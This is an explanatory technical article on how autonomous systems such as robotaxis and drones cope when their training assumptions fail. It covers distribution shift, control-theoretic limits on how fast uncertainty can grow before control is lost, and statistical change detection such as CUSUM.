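# How autonomous systems should act when their training assumptions fail and uncertainty grows quickly

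## Autonomous systems and the assumptions they are trained on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

An autonomous system is a machine or program that repeatedly senses, decides and acts without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, household robots and share-trading programs. Engineers build and test such a system for a range of expected conditions, called its design conditions or, in driving, its "operational design domain". A robotaxi company might limit its cars to mapped streets and dry weather. If the weather turns wet during a trip, the car is outside its design conditions and has to respond, often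 within seconds and with nobody at the wheel. Working out how it should respond involves control theory and statistics as much as machine learning.

### Where assumptions enter

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a delivery drone whose software runs in four stages. Perception turns camera images and other readings into an estimate of where the drone is and what surrounds it. Prediction estimates what the other things in the scene will do next. Planning chooses a course, and control sets the propellers to follow it. As the drone moves, its cameras take in a new scene and the loop repeats. Some robots instead use a single learned function that maps observations to actions. In either design, the rule that turns observations into actions is called the controller, and a learned controller is called a policy.

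An autonomous system operates in a closed loop, so each output affects the next input. A drone that misjudges its height flies somewhere else and takes its next image from there, whereas a program that mislabels one photograph in an album still gets the same next photograph.

Assumptions enter this loop at several points. One is that new inputs will resemble the training data, so a vision model trained on daytime images may fail at night. Another is that the machine will keep moving as its learned model predicts. A drone's motors and other moving parts wear, and Sinha and colleagues warn that slow wear can make those predictions dangerously inaccurate. A third is that the sensors are detecting the surroundings, which stops being true when a passenger accidentally covers one. A fourth is that the objective, taken literally, matches what the user wants. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*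 (2017), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible. Following that command literally could mean breaking laws, injuring pedestrians and even killing the people in the car.

### Shift, ignorance and chance

Statisticians treat training examples as draws from a probability distribution over inputs and their correct outputs. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the one the system encounters in use. Different kinds of shift need different fixes. When the drone flies at night, the inputs change but the correct label for a pedestrian does not, which is covariate shift. In a country with more people on the streets, "pedestrian" is the correct label more often, which is label shift. Worn motors cause concept shift, which is worse because the relation between input and output changes,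 so the same command lifts the drone less than it used to.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes an input or situation unlike those in the training data. Sinha and colleagues point out that the term has no agreed exact meaning. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, gives one reason. Images and radar returns contain so many numbers that every input lies far from every other, which makes it hard to define where the training data's coverage ends.

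A model can also fail without any shift, on a rare input of which it saw too few examples in training. Uncertainty from such a lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and observation can reduce it, unlike uncertainty from chance. A drone in a new district could learn from a few passes how windy a certain street corner usually is, but no number of passes would let it predict the strength of the next gust. A system can therefore sometimes resolve epistemic uncertainty by taking time to collect more data, but it needs a safety margin to allow for chance. Telling the two apart is harder than the definitions suggest, because image classifiers often give high confidence scores to wrong answers on out-of-distribution inputs.

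### Known and unknown unknowns

At a news briefing in February 2002, the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld distinguished between things we know, things we know we do not know, and "the ones we don't know, we don't know". *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) opens with this quotation. In a presidential address to the main American association for artificial intelligence, Dietterich used the same terms to divide the field's history into three periods.

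The period of known knowns ran from 1958 to 1984. Researchers worked on theorem proving, chess, checkers, and planning in toy worlds of blocks. A chess program may be unsure of the best move, but the board and the rules determine it, and a deeper search would find it.

Programs began to handle known unknowns around 1980, in applications such as medical diagnosis. A diagnostic program cannot observe the disease directly, but it has a list of possible diseases and a probability distribution linking them to symptoms and laboratory tests, and it updates the probabilities with each new result. Most standard methods for acting under uncertainty likewise define the uncertain quantities, give them a joint distribution, and update it as new data arrive.

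An unknown unknown is a possibility that the system's model does not represent at all. Dietterich gives an example from his laboratory at Oregon State University, which trained a vision system to sort images of stream insects into 54 groups. The system did well on test images, but real net samples also contain leaves, twigs, worms and other bugs. Training had divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so the system had to classify a twig as some kind of insect. The researchers tried having it reject any image it classified with low confidence. When they set the threshold so that the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20 percent of the insects from the 54 groups and accepted more than 20 percent of the other objects.

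They could have added a category for twigs, but the next net might have brought up a bottle cap. Dietterich gives two reasons why adding categories can't produce a complete model. The first is the qualification problem, an old result in AI research that nobody can list every precondition of an action. A car engine needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also won't start if a potato is blocking the tail pipe. Nobody can list every consequence of an action either. The second reason is statistical. Error rises with the complexity of a model and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

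The second reason has become somewhat weaker as training sets have grown. The National Academies acknowledge that models such as GPT have a much broader scope than earlier models, but add that this breadth makes it harder to characterise, for safety purposes, the environments in which they can be used. The argument about the potato does not depend on the size of the training set.

### How the requirement entered AI safety

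The idea that an AI system should cope with what its designers left out is older than the AI safety agendas. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, traces it to Eric Horvitz's 2008 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It reached safety research partly through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on risks from AI. The abstract of one of the institute's proposals, *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, set the aim of behaving "safely and conservatively" where the agent's model leaves out most of the environment.

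The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as input for a conference, covered the requirement under several headings. Under verification, it listed adaptive control, the branch of control theory for systems whose parameters vary or are unknown at the start. Under validation, it warned that even verified software can rest on false assumptions about the environment. Under a third heading, it covered open-world models and robustness to distribution shift, and noted that designers will often not know in advance which way conditions will drift, or how far. It also included a combination that Rumsfeld had left out, the "unknown knowns", which are consequences of what a system already knows that it has not yet worked out. A robot with only a tenth of a second to plan will miss some of these consequences even when its model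 is right.

Four years later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) treated this problem as part of robustness, the first of their four problem areas. They gave the example of a car that should recognize stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or made of lights, but ignore one on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. Each case is rare, but together such cases still caused failures in driverless cars that had learned from petabytes of driving data. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that models will have to adapt after deployment because training cannot anticipate everything, and they called for methods that let models do so quickly.

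In a more recent report, the National Academies write from a safety engineering perspective that traditional safety arguments rely on the system working in environments like those its designers considered. A newer standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs when nothing in the system has broken but it meets a situation beyond its abilities. The National Academies consider such encounters inevitable for learned components in open worlds. They ask that systems detect novelty and then widen the margin of safety, by slowing down or leaving more room around an unknown object, and that engineers later add the new case to the training data.

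An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards expect critical subsystems to fail at rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since a misread image does not necessarily cause an accident. Even so, according to the report, it is essentially impossible to close the gap by statistical learning alone, so the rest of the system has to make decisions on the assumption that perception will often be uncertain.

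### Why uncertainty grows during an event

A system that has just met something unfamiliar can become more uncertain with every second that passes. Part of the cause is physical. An unstable system is one whose deviations grow by themselves unless something corrects them, like a broom balanced on a palm. A small example captures the difficulty. A machine is meant to follow a line and has strayed from it by x metres. Left alone it strays faster the further out it is, and it can push back with a correction u of at most 1 metre per second in either direction:

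dx/dt = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

At 10 centimetres from the line, the machine drifts outwards at 20 centimetres per second, which the correction easily overcomes. At one metre, it drifts at 2 metres per second, and even the strongest correction only halves that. With no correction, the deviation multiplies by about 7.4 every second, so 10 centimetres become 74 after one second and nearly 5.5 metres after two. At some point the machine drifts too far to return. Its time budget is the time between the failure of an assumption and that point.

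Uncertainty about the machine's position grows at the same rate as the deviation. If the sensors leave the position uncertain by one centimetre, two possible starting points one centimetre apart will be 55 centimetres apart after two seconds, even under the same corrections. A forecast that was good enough for the next tenth of a second is therefore useless for the next two seconds.

The model also becomes less accurate. Engineers fit a learned model to data from ordinary operation, and it is least reliable far from those conditions. Results in domain adaptation theory, which Sinha and colleagues summarise, link the loss of accuracy to how easily a classifier can tell the new data from the old. As a machine drifts from its intended path, its states become easier to tell apart from its training data.

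A system's own mistakes can also take it outside the conditions it was trained on. Researchers know this problem best from imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert's demonstrations. An expert driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the demonstrations come from there. A small copying error puts the policy slightly to one side, where it has fewer examples, so its next error is larger and takes it further out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces this compounding back to Dean Pomerleau's 1988 work, at the beginning of imitation learning.

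How quickly a learned policy's errors grow depends on the kind of action it takes. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) compares policies that choose from a finite list, such as the next word in a text, with policies that set a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle. The error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task when the actions come from a finite list, but it can grow exponentially when they are continuous, even in a stable system, one that damps out any disturbance on its own. In the paper's experiments, giving such a system random inputs or none at all produced larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller errors than any of them by the end.

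The result for stable systems applies when the expert and the copy are both simple, smooth rules, and the paper offers evidence that richer policies can lessen the problem. For unstable systems, the paper finds that no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, without interacting with the system, can avoid exponential growth.

An autonomous system's mistakes can also change the environment it operates in. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, in the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements, and their trades triggered further reactions that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes.

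### The possible responses

A system in this position has several options, which it can combine. It can withstand the change if its engineers gave it a fixed controller that works for a range of conditions; in the example, this would be a rule that works for any growth rate in some interval around 2. It can adapt by estimating the true growth rate as it runs and adjusting its corrections to match. It can fall back on a simpler controller or action that its designers judged safe in advance. It can also ask a person for help or decline to take the action. Interviewed by Creighton (2018) in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, Dietterich suggested that a car that detects an anomaly might slow down and pull off the road, and offered the rule of thumb that "removing energy from the system is a good idea". He did not think this would always work. If the unfamiliar object is a blanket of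 snow on an icy day, the car's response also has to account for whether the vehicles behind it can stop.

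## How fast uncertainty can grow before control is lost

In the running example, dx/dt = 2x + u, a machine x metres from its line drifts outwards at 2x metres per second and can push back at up to 1 metre per second. At full correction, it therefore moves outwards at 2x − 1 metres per second. Below half a metre this speed is negative, so the machine returns to the line. At half a metre the drift and the correction cancel, and further out the machine keeps moving away whatever its controller does. Its recoverable region, the set of states from which some available action can still prevent failure, is therefore the positions within 0.5 metres of the line.

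### The time budget

If an assumption fails when the machine is 1 centimetre from the line, and the machine makes no useful correction from then on, its deviation after t seconds is 0.01 × e^(2t) metres. This reaches 0.5 metres when t = ln(50)/2, or about 1.96 seconds. Detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm it triggers, uses up part of this time, as do choosing a response and moving the actuators.

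For a growth rate a, a maximum correction U and an initial deviation x₀, the recoverable limit is U/a and the time budget is

T = (1/a) × ln(U / (a x₀)).

| Change to the example | Recoverable limit | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 m | 1.96 s |
| Initial deviation of 1 mm instead of 1 cm | 0.50 m | 3.11 s |
| Correction twice as strong | 1.00 m | 2.30 s |
| Growth rate twice as high | 0.25 m | 0.80 s |
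| Full correction in the wrong direction | 0.50 m | 0.34 s |

The time before control is lost grows only logarithmically with precision, so keeping the machine ten times closer to its line adds 1.15 seconds. Doubling the strength of its motors adds 0.35 seconds. A higher growth rate has a larger effect, because it shrinks the recoverable region and also carries the machine to the edge of that region sooner. In the table's worst case, the controller pushes at full strength in the wrong direction, perhaps because a fault has reversed the effect of its commands, and control is lost in about a sixth of the time it would take if the controller did nothing.

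A late correction also takes longer to work. From 25 centimetres, full correction brings the machine back to the line in 0.35 seconds. From 40 centimetres it takes 0.80 seconds, and from 49 centimetres 1.96 seconds. At 49 centimetres the machine moves inwards at only 2 centimetres per second, so a steady wind pushing it outwards at 3 centimetres per second would overcome the correction. Engineers who expect disturbances must therefore treat the usable region as smaller than the theoretical one.

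### How much information a controller needs

This calculation assumes that the controller has an accurate measurement of x. Suppose instead that it can only place x within an interval, and that the system's growth multiplies the interval's width by λ at every step. Corrections shift the interval without narrowing it. A message of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so at best it picks out one of 2^R equal parts of the interval. After one step and one message, the width is λ/2^R times what it was, so it shrinks only if R is greater than log₂ λ.

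A controller needs bits for each unstable direction in a system. By the data-rate theorem, it can stabilize a linear system only if it receives more bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the unstable growth factors. For growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.8, the sum is 1 + 0.58, or 1.58 bits per step. The direction with factor 0.8 adds nothing because deviations in it die out on their own. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) describes this critical rate as the rate at which the system generates uncertainty. For the machine in the running example, it is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 bits per second.

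A working camera delivers millions of bits per second, so the limit seldom matters until something covers a sensor or a radio link fails. The controller then receives no bits about its position, and the interval widens by a factor of 7.4 every second.

The classical theorem also assumes that the controller has an exact model of the system, including its growth rate. Kostina, Peres and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018). In their system, the growth factor is a fresh random draw at each step, with no upper limit, and the controller receives a fixed number of bits per step. They proved that some finite number of bits is enough to stabilize the system if the variance of the growth factor is below 1 and very large values are sufficiently rare.

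The controller has two modes. In the normal mode, the state lies inside the predicted interval, and each message narrows that interval. If an unusually large growth factor pushes the state outside, the controller switches to an emergency mode. It then applies no correction, because it has no good estimate to base one on, and multiplies the interval's width by a constant at each step until the interval contains the state again. The proof works because emergencies are rare and short enough for the normal mode to recover from them. It bounds the average squared deviation over time, but not how far the system can deviate in a single emergency, so a machine with half a metre to spare could be lost during the first one.

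### When the effect of a correction is unpredictable

A controller may also be unable to predict what its own corrections will do. A car on patchy ice is an example, since the same turn of the wheel has a different effect from one metre to the next. A simple model is

x_next = a x + b u,

where the growth factor a and the control gain b are fresh, independent random draws at every step. Let a have mean A and variance s_a², and let b have mean B and variance s_b². The controller measures x exactly and applies u = −k x. The average of the squared deviation after the step is then

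[(A − B k)² + s_a² + k² s_b²] × x².

A larger k removes more of the expected growth, through the first term, but it also magnifies the randomness of the gain, through the last. The best compromise is k = A B / (B² + s_b²), which leaves a multiplier of

s_a² + A² s_b² / (B² + s_b²).

The mean square shrinks from step to step if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. No controller can prevent that growth, because k already accounts for every correction the controller could choose. In *The uncertainty threshold principle*, Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1976) showed for a scalar example of this type that the optimal control problem over an unlimited time has no solution once the uncertainty passes a threshold.

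If the growth factor is 2 and the gain has mean 1, the multiplier becomes 4 s_b² / (1 + s_b²). This is below 1 only if the variance of the gain, s_b², is below 1/3, which means a standard deviation below about 58 percent of the mean. With a variance of 0.25, the mean square falls by 20 percent a step, and with a variance of 0.5 it rises by a third. The best correction is also smaller when the gain is less predictable. With a perfectly predictable gain, the best k is 2, which cancels the deviation in one step, and at the threshold it is 1.5.

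When the gain is exact, the condition reduces to s_a² < 1, which does not depend on the mean growth factor. In this model, a controller can therefore stabilize a system that multiplies deviations by 100 at every step, but not one that multiplies them by 0 or 3 with equal probability. This result assumes that the correction can be arbitrarily large. In the running example the correction is limited, so fast growth is dangerous even when it is perfectly predictable.

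Ranade and Sahai reached the same threshold from information theory. They defined the control capacity of an unreliable actuator as the fastest rate, in bits per step, at which a controller can use it to remove uncertainty from the system. A system is stabilizable if this capacity exceeds the logarithm of its growth factor. For stability in the mean-square sense the capacity is

½ log₂(1 + B²/s_b²),

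which resembles Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, with B²/s_b² in place of the signal-to-noise ratio. A growth factor of 2 needs a capacity of more than 1 bit. This requires 1 + 1/s_b² to exceed 4, so the variance must again be below 1/3.

Their definition also covers other meanings of "stable", and the answer depends heavily on the meaning. Suppose the gain is equally likely to take any value in an interval centred on 1, and the growth factor is 2. Guaranteeing that the state never leaves a fixed range requires the gain to stay between 0.5 and 1.5. Mean-square stability is possible for any interval narrower than 0 to 2. With an interval from −0.2 to 2.2, the mean square grows by about 30 percent a step even under the best controller. Yet a controller with k = 2 shrinks the typical deviation, measured by its geometric mean, by about 12 percent a step.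 The state is usually small, but rare, very large excursions drive up the mean square.

A drone flying in open sky might tolerate such excursions, but the machine in the running example would not, because one trip beyond half a metre ends the run. It therefore needs the strictest guarantee. Ranade and Sahai showed that no controller can provide that guarantee for a growing system if the gain follows an unbounded distribution, such as the normal.

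Most of these results concern a single quantity. *Stabilizability of Vector Systems with Uniform Actuation Unpredictability* (Arya, Chiu and Ranade, 2021) considers systems with several growing quantities and one control, which pushes in a random direction at each step. The controller measures the direction before choosing how hard to push. It can stabilize the system at any growth rate if only one quantity grows, but if two grow by the same factor, it can do so only up to a factor of √2 (about 1.41), because a push that helps with one quantity can worsen the other.

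Arya and colleagues compare this with systems that lose some commands or measurements at random. The share of measurements a system can tolerate losing depends only on the fastest-growing quantity, while the share of commands depends on the product of all the growth factors. With two quantities that each grow by a factor of 1.4, the system can lose at most 26 percent of its commands. They say the limits differ because an estimator can revise an old estimate when new data arrive, but a controller has to act at every step without information about the future.

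### When the law of motion is unknown

The thresholds for random gains arise because each gain is drawn independently, so earlier gains don't help predict the next. A worn motor's gain may be unknown, but it stays roughly the same from one second to the next, so a controller can estimate it. For linear systems with constant unknown parameters, control theorists have long had methods that estimate and stabilize at the same time. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* surveys results beyond that case. The theorems apply to every possible rule for computing a correction from past observations, so a better learning algorithm can't overcome the limits they establish.

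Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, took the extreme case in which the law of motion is a wholly unknown function f:

y_next = f(y) + u + noise.

The noise is bounded, but the designer doesn't know the bound. All the designer knows about the function f is a limit L on how fast it can change. Over large distances, two inputs a distance D apart give outputs at most about L × D apart. Xie and Guo proved that one feedback rule stabilizes every such function if L is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91). At or above that value, every feedback rule fails for at least one function in the class.

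Their rule explains where the number comes from. To estimate f at the current state, it takes the nearest state that the system has visited before and assumes that f has the same value there. It then aims for the middle of the range of states visited so far, where a good neighbour is most likely to be at hand. Suppose that the current state lies a distance d outside the previous range, and that the range including it has width R. The estimate of f can be wrong by up to L d, so the next state can land up to L d from the middle and therefore up to L d − R/2 outside the range. Writing R_n for the width after n steps, the worst case satisfies

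R_(n+1) = (L + ½) R_n − L R_(n−1).

The solutions can grow forever if L is at least 3/2 + √2, but they oscillate or die out if L is smaller. The range of visited states can't get narrower, so when the equation gives a smaller width than before, the next state has landed inside the range and the escape has ended.

For L = 2, starting from two states one unit apart, the worst-case range widens to 2.5, 4.25 and 5.6 units, then stops widening because the next state falls inside it. For L = 3, it widens to 3.5, 9.25 and 21.9 units and never stops. At L = 2.9, just below the threshold, it does stop, but only after growing by a factor of more than a hundred billion. That system is mathematically stable because its state remains bounded, but a real machine would have failed long before the widening stopped. The threshold marks where stabilization becomes impossible in principle, and a machine with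 a limited recoverable region needs L to be well below it.

The critical value also depends on how much the designer knows about f. If f is known to be symmetric, each observation at y also reveals the value at −y, and the critical value rises. Xie and Guo note that engineers usually know something about most practical systems. Greater complexity lowers the critical value. If the next state depends on the last two states instead of one, Guo's formula rules out stabilization from about L = 1.8 upward. Guo's survey left open whether stabilization is always possible below that value.

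### Why good estimates can come too late

One might expect learning to be easy if only a single number is unknown. Guo considered

y_next = θ f(y) + u + noise,

where f is a known function that grows like y^b for large y, and θ is an unknown constant. Without noise, a single step reveals θ exactly, and the controller can cancel the unwanted motion from then on, however large b is. With normally distributed noise the outcome depends on b. If b is below 4, a controller that estimates θ by least squares stabilizes the system. If b is 4 or more, then under any controller there is a positive probability that the state grows without limit, faster than exponentially.

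The estimates are consistent, which means that they converge to the true value of θ as data accumulate. They even converge very quickly, because large states make the effect of θ stand out from the noise. After a step that started from a state of size y_(n−1), the remaining error in θ is roughly 1 / y_(n−1)^b. At the next step, however, the system multiplies this error by y_n^b. The next state is therefore of size

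y_(n+1) ≈ (y_n / y_(n−1))^b.

Suppose a run of bad luck has taken the state from 10 to 100. With b = 3, the following states are about 1,000, 1,000 and 1, and the controller has recovered. With b = 5, they are about 10⁵, 10¹⁵ and 10⁵⁰. The error in θ falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁵ over the same steps, but each estimate is available one step late, and by then the state has grown too much for the improvement to compensate. Taking logarithms turns the formula into an equation like the one for the width R, whose solutions stop oscillating at the critical value b = 4.

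The argument applies beyond the fourth-power law, which few vehicles obey and none obeys at every distance. If a controller's error at the next step is its remaining uncertainty multiplied by the system's growth, it has to reduce that uncertainty faster than the system grows, and converging in the long run is not enough. Extra unknowns make this harder, and with many unknown parameters, Guo's results generally rule out stabilization for any growth faster than linear.

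The interval between measurements matters for the same reason. For a system that moves continuously, dx/dt = f(x) + u, suppose the designer knows only that the size of f(x) is at most L|x| plus a constant. The controller measures the state every h seconds and holds its correction constant in between. Guo reports that the controller can stabilize every such system if L × h is below log 4, or about 1.39. If L × h is above 7.53, then for every controller there is a system it cannot stabilize. At L × h = 8, that system's state can quadruple between measurements. The range between 1.39 and 7.53 was also unresolved when Guo wrote.

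With L = 2, as in the running example, these limits correspond to one measurement every 0.69 seconds and one every 3.8 seconds. Both limits assume that corrections can be any size. If corrections are limited to 1 metre per second, a machine that starts 1 centimetre off target and waits 2 seconds for its first measurement will have left the recoverable region by then.

Guo's last condition concerns a linear system that switches at random between two known models, such as a vehicle that crosses alternating patches of dry and icy road. The controller can't observe directly which model applies. Let the growth factors be A₁ and A₂, and let p be the probability of a switch at each step. The system is stabilizable if and only if

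(A₂ − A₁)² × p(1 − p) < 1.

The left-hand side is the variance of the next growth factor for a controller that has worked out the current model, so the condition is the uncertainty threshold again. If the two factors differ by less than 2, the controller can cope with any switching rate. If they differ by 3, it can cope only if p is below about 13 percent or above about 87 percent. Very frequent switching is harmless because it is almost as predictable as no switching.

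### The price of learning in a single run

Researchers can restart a simulated controller after every crash, but a machine that meets a new condition in use has to learn the new dynamics in one continuous run, while its state is growing. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (Treven, Curi and colleagues, 2020) divides this process into two stages. Until the machine finds a controller that stabilizes it, its cost grows exponentially. After that, the gap between its total cost and that of the best possible controller grows only linearly with time. Most work on learning to control assumed that the designer supplies a stabilizing controller at the start, which removes the first stage.

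Chen and Hazan (2020) drop that assumption in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*. They study systems of the form x_next = A x + B u + noise, where x is now a list of d numbers and A and B are unknown matrices. An algorithm's regret is its total cost minus that of the best controller in a reference class. They proved that for every algorithm there is a system on which the regret is exponential in the size of the system, a measure that includes d. This holds even without noise, and even for algorithms that choose their actions at random.

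In the proof, A is a matrix of random numbers, and the controls act directly on every component of the state. If the controller knew A, it could apply u = −A x and bring the state to zero in one step. But it has to learn A by observing its effect on the states and controls that occur, and each step reveals this effect in only a few directions. Part of each new state lies in directions the controller has not yet explored, and it can't cancel that part because it has no information about what A does there. With high probability, the squared size of this part at least doubles at every step. After d/8 steps, where d is the number of state variables, it is at least 2^(d/8 − 1), and the controller has still explored at most a quarter of the directions. With 800 state variables, the squared size is at least 2⁹⁹ after 100 steps.

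Chen and Hazan also gave an algorithm that comes close to this bound. It injects exponentially large test signals to drown out any disturbance, works out the matrices from the response, and then brings the state back down. They left open whether smaller signals would work. A machine whose correction is bounded, such as the one in the running example, can't use this method.

Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, found that the number of samples needed to stabilize a system can be exponential in the number of state variables, even when deviations do not grow exponentially by themselves. This happens when there are fewer controls than state variables, so that the controller influences some variables only through others. In their simplest example, the control sets the second of two variables, which changes the first through a coupling α.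 The controller needs the correct sign of α, and the weaker the coupling, the more samples it takes to determine that sign through the noise.

No fixed linear correction works for both signs of α, because one that returns the first variable to zero when α is positive drives it away when α is negative. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) draws a general connection between systems that are hard to learn to stabilize and systems that a single controller can't stabilize together. Tsiamis and colleagues also show that, if the couplings are not too weak, the number of samples needed is at most exponential in the controllability index, which is the number of steps a control needs to influence every variable. A system with many variables is therefore still learnable if its chain of influence is short.

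The exponential bounds describe the worst system in a class. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Hu, Wierman and Qu, 2022) shows that a linear system can be stabilized after learning only part of it. A linear system breaks down into modes, each of which grows or shrinks by its own factor. The modes that shrink need no control, so the paper's algorithm learns only the ones that grow, called unstable modes. If k of the n modes are unstable, it finds a stabilizing controller after about k × log n steps, where earlier methods needed a number proportional to n. The state therefore grows to a size roughly exponential in k instead of n.

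The algorithm first lets the system run without control. The stable modes die away and the unstable ones dominate, so the observed states soon lie almost entirely in the unstable directions. The algorithm then fits a small model of the motion in those directions, applies a few test inputs to measure how the controls affect them, and computes a correction that cancels the growth. It applies this correction only once every few steps, so any disturbance to the stable modes has time to fade.

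This is consistent with Chen and Hazan's result, because about 39 out of 40 modes are unstable in the random matrices of their proof, so k is nearly as large as n. Hu and colleagues assume no noise, controls that act effectively on every unstable direction, and suitably separated growth factors. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) extends the method to bounded noise and to systems with fewer controls than unstable modes, with a similar limit on the growth of the state. Both versions still let the deviation grow while they collect data. At ten measurements a second, the machine in the running example gets 19 measurements before it leaves its recoverable region, and the constants in the bounds could use up many of them.

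A controller can also stop learning well before its model is accurate. Treven and colleagues' method keeps a set of all systems consistent with the data so far, at a chosen confidence level. After each step it checks whether a single controller would stabilize every system in the set, and stops exploring as soon as one does. The set starts smaller when the designer knows more in advance.

In the running example, a designer might know only that the growth rate is below 4 and which way the correction pushes. The machine then has nothing to learn, because a correction of four times the deviation, capped at 1 metre per second, returns it to the line for any such growth rate if it starts inside the recoverable region. If the direction of the push is unknown, the machine has to test it. A full-strength push in the wrong direction for a tenth of a second takes it from 1 centimetre off the line to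 about 12, and it can still return. If it takes 0.34 seconds to recognize the mistake, it reaches the edge of the recoverable region.

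## Detecting that conditions have changed

A controller built to tolerate a change can keep operating without detecting it. But a system needs an alarm before it can fall back, ask for help or decline to act. In the running example, the alarm has to come within the 1.96-second time budget.

A detector computes a number from what the system observes and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. It can use the latest input alone, a recent run of measurements, or a long record of errors.

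### Scores for a single input

Output confidence is the score that needs the least extra computation, because the model already calculates it. A classifier, or a policy that chooses from a finite list of actions, gives each option a probability, and the detector raises an alarm when the largest probability is too low. These probabilities only compare the listed options with each other, so a classifier trained on stream insects can give one of the insects a high probability when shown a twig.

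Another score is distance in feature space. A network's inner layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar inputs tend to get similar features. Engineers store the features of the training inputs and measure how far a new input's features are from the nearest stored ones. Alternatively, they compute the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the training average in units of the data's spread. If one feature normally varies by 10 and another by 1, a difference of 5 from the average is ordinary for the first but extreme for the second. A related method, Deep SVDD, trains a network to pack the training inputs into the smallest possible sphere. The anomaly score is then the distance from the sphere's centre, as *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explains.

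Ensemble disagreement requires several copies of a model, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies agree where the training data determined the answer and tend to differ elsewhere. If five copies put a drone's height between 10.0 and 10.2 metres, the estimate is probably sound, but if they range from 6 to 19 metres, it is not. Running five copies takes five times the computation. Sampling several actions from a single model takes less, but *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for robots, found that drawing ten actions instead of one still slowed two large robot models by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

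All these scores need a threshold, and it must be very high if the detector checks each input separately. At 10 inputs a second, if one normal input in 1,000 crosses the threshold, the detector raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. To get only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the threshold must be high enough that only one normal input in 36 million crosses it, which is 5.4 standard deviations above the mean if the score follows a normal distribution. If a change in conditions then raises the average score by one standard deviation, the detector takes about six hours on average to raise an alarm.

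### Adding up the evidence

A small shift that is invisible in one measurement becomes obvious over many. The statistician E. S. Page used this fact in 1954 to design a test for industrial inspection, now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running total S and updates it with each measurement x:

S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + ln[p₁(x_n) / p₀(x_n)]).

Here p₀ is the probability density of the measurement under normal conditions and p₁ is its density after the change. A measurement that is more likely after the change raises the total, and one that is more likely under normal conditions lowers it. For measurements with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 1, the rule becomes

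S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + x_n − ½).

To detect a change in conditions, a system can add each new measurement to a running total, subtract 0.5, and reset the total to zero if it is negative. The measurement might be the gap between a machine's predicted and actual motion, or one of the single-input scores. Starting from zero, readings of 0.3, 1.8, 0.9 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.8. Under normal conditions, the subtraction pulls the total down by half a unit per reading on average, so it stays near zero. The reset prevents a long quiet period from building up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. After conditions change, the total rises by about half a unit per reading until it reaches the alarm threshold h.

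The average number of samples between false alarms is at least e^h, so a designer who wants N samples between false alarms can set h = ln N. The total then takes about ln N / 0.5 samples to reach h. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the total climbs by δ²/2 per sample instead of 0.5. At 10 samples a second, the approximate delays are as follows.

| Size of the shift | One false alarm every 17 minutes | One false alarm every 1,000 hours |
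|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 7.4 s | 13.9 s |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.8 s | 3.5 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the more sensitive setting raises the alarm about 0.1 seconds before the budget of 1.96 seconds runs out. The machine is then about 40 centimetres from its line, and full correction can still bring it back. With the stricter setting, the alarm comes a second and a half too late. A finer approximation shortens both delays by about a third of a second, but the stricter setting is still too late. The delay also varies by most of a second from one event to the next, so even the sensitive setting would sometimes be too slow.

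A car that pulled over at every alarm on the sensitive setting would make three or four needless stops an hour. Even if each car had only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars would still have about one every hour. But detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. Stretching that interval 3,600-fold, from 17 minutes to 1,000 hours, less than doubles the delay.

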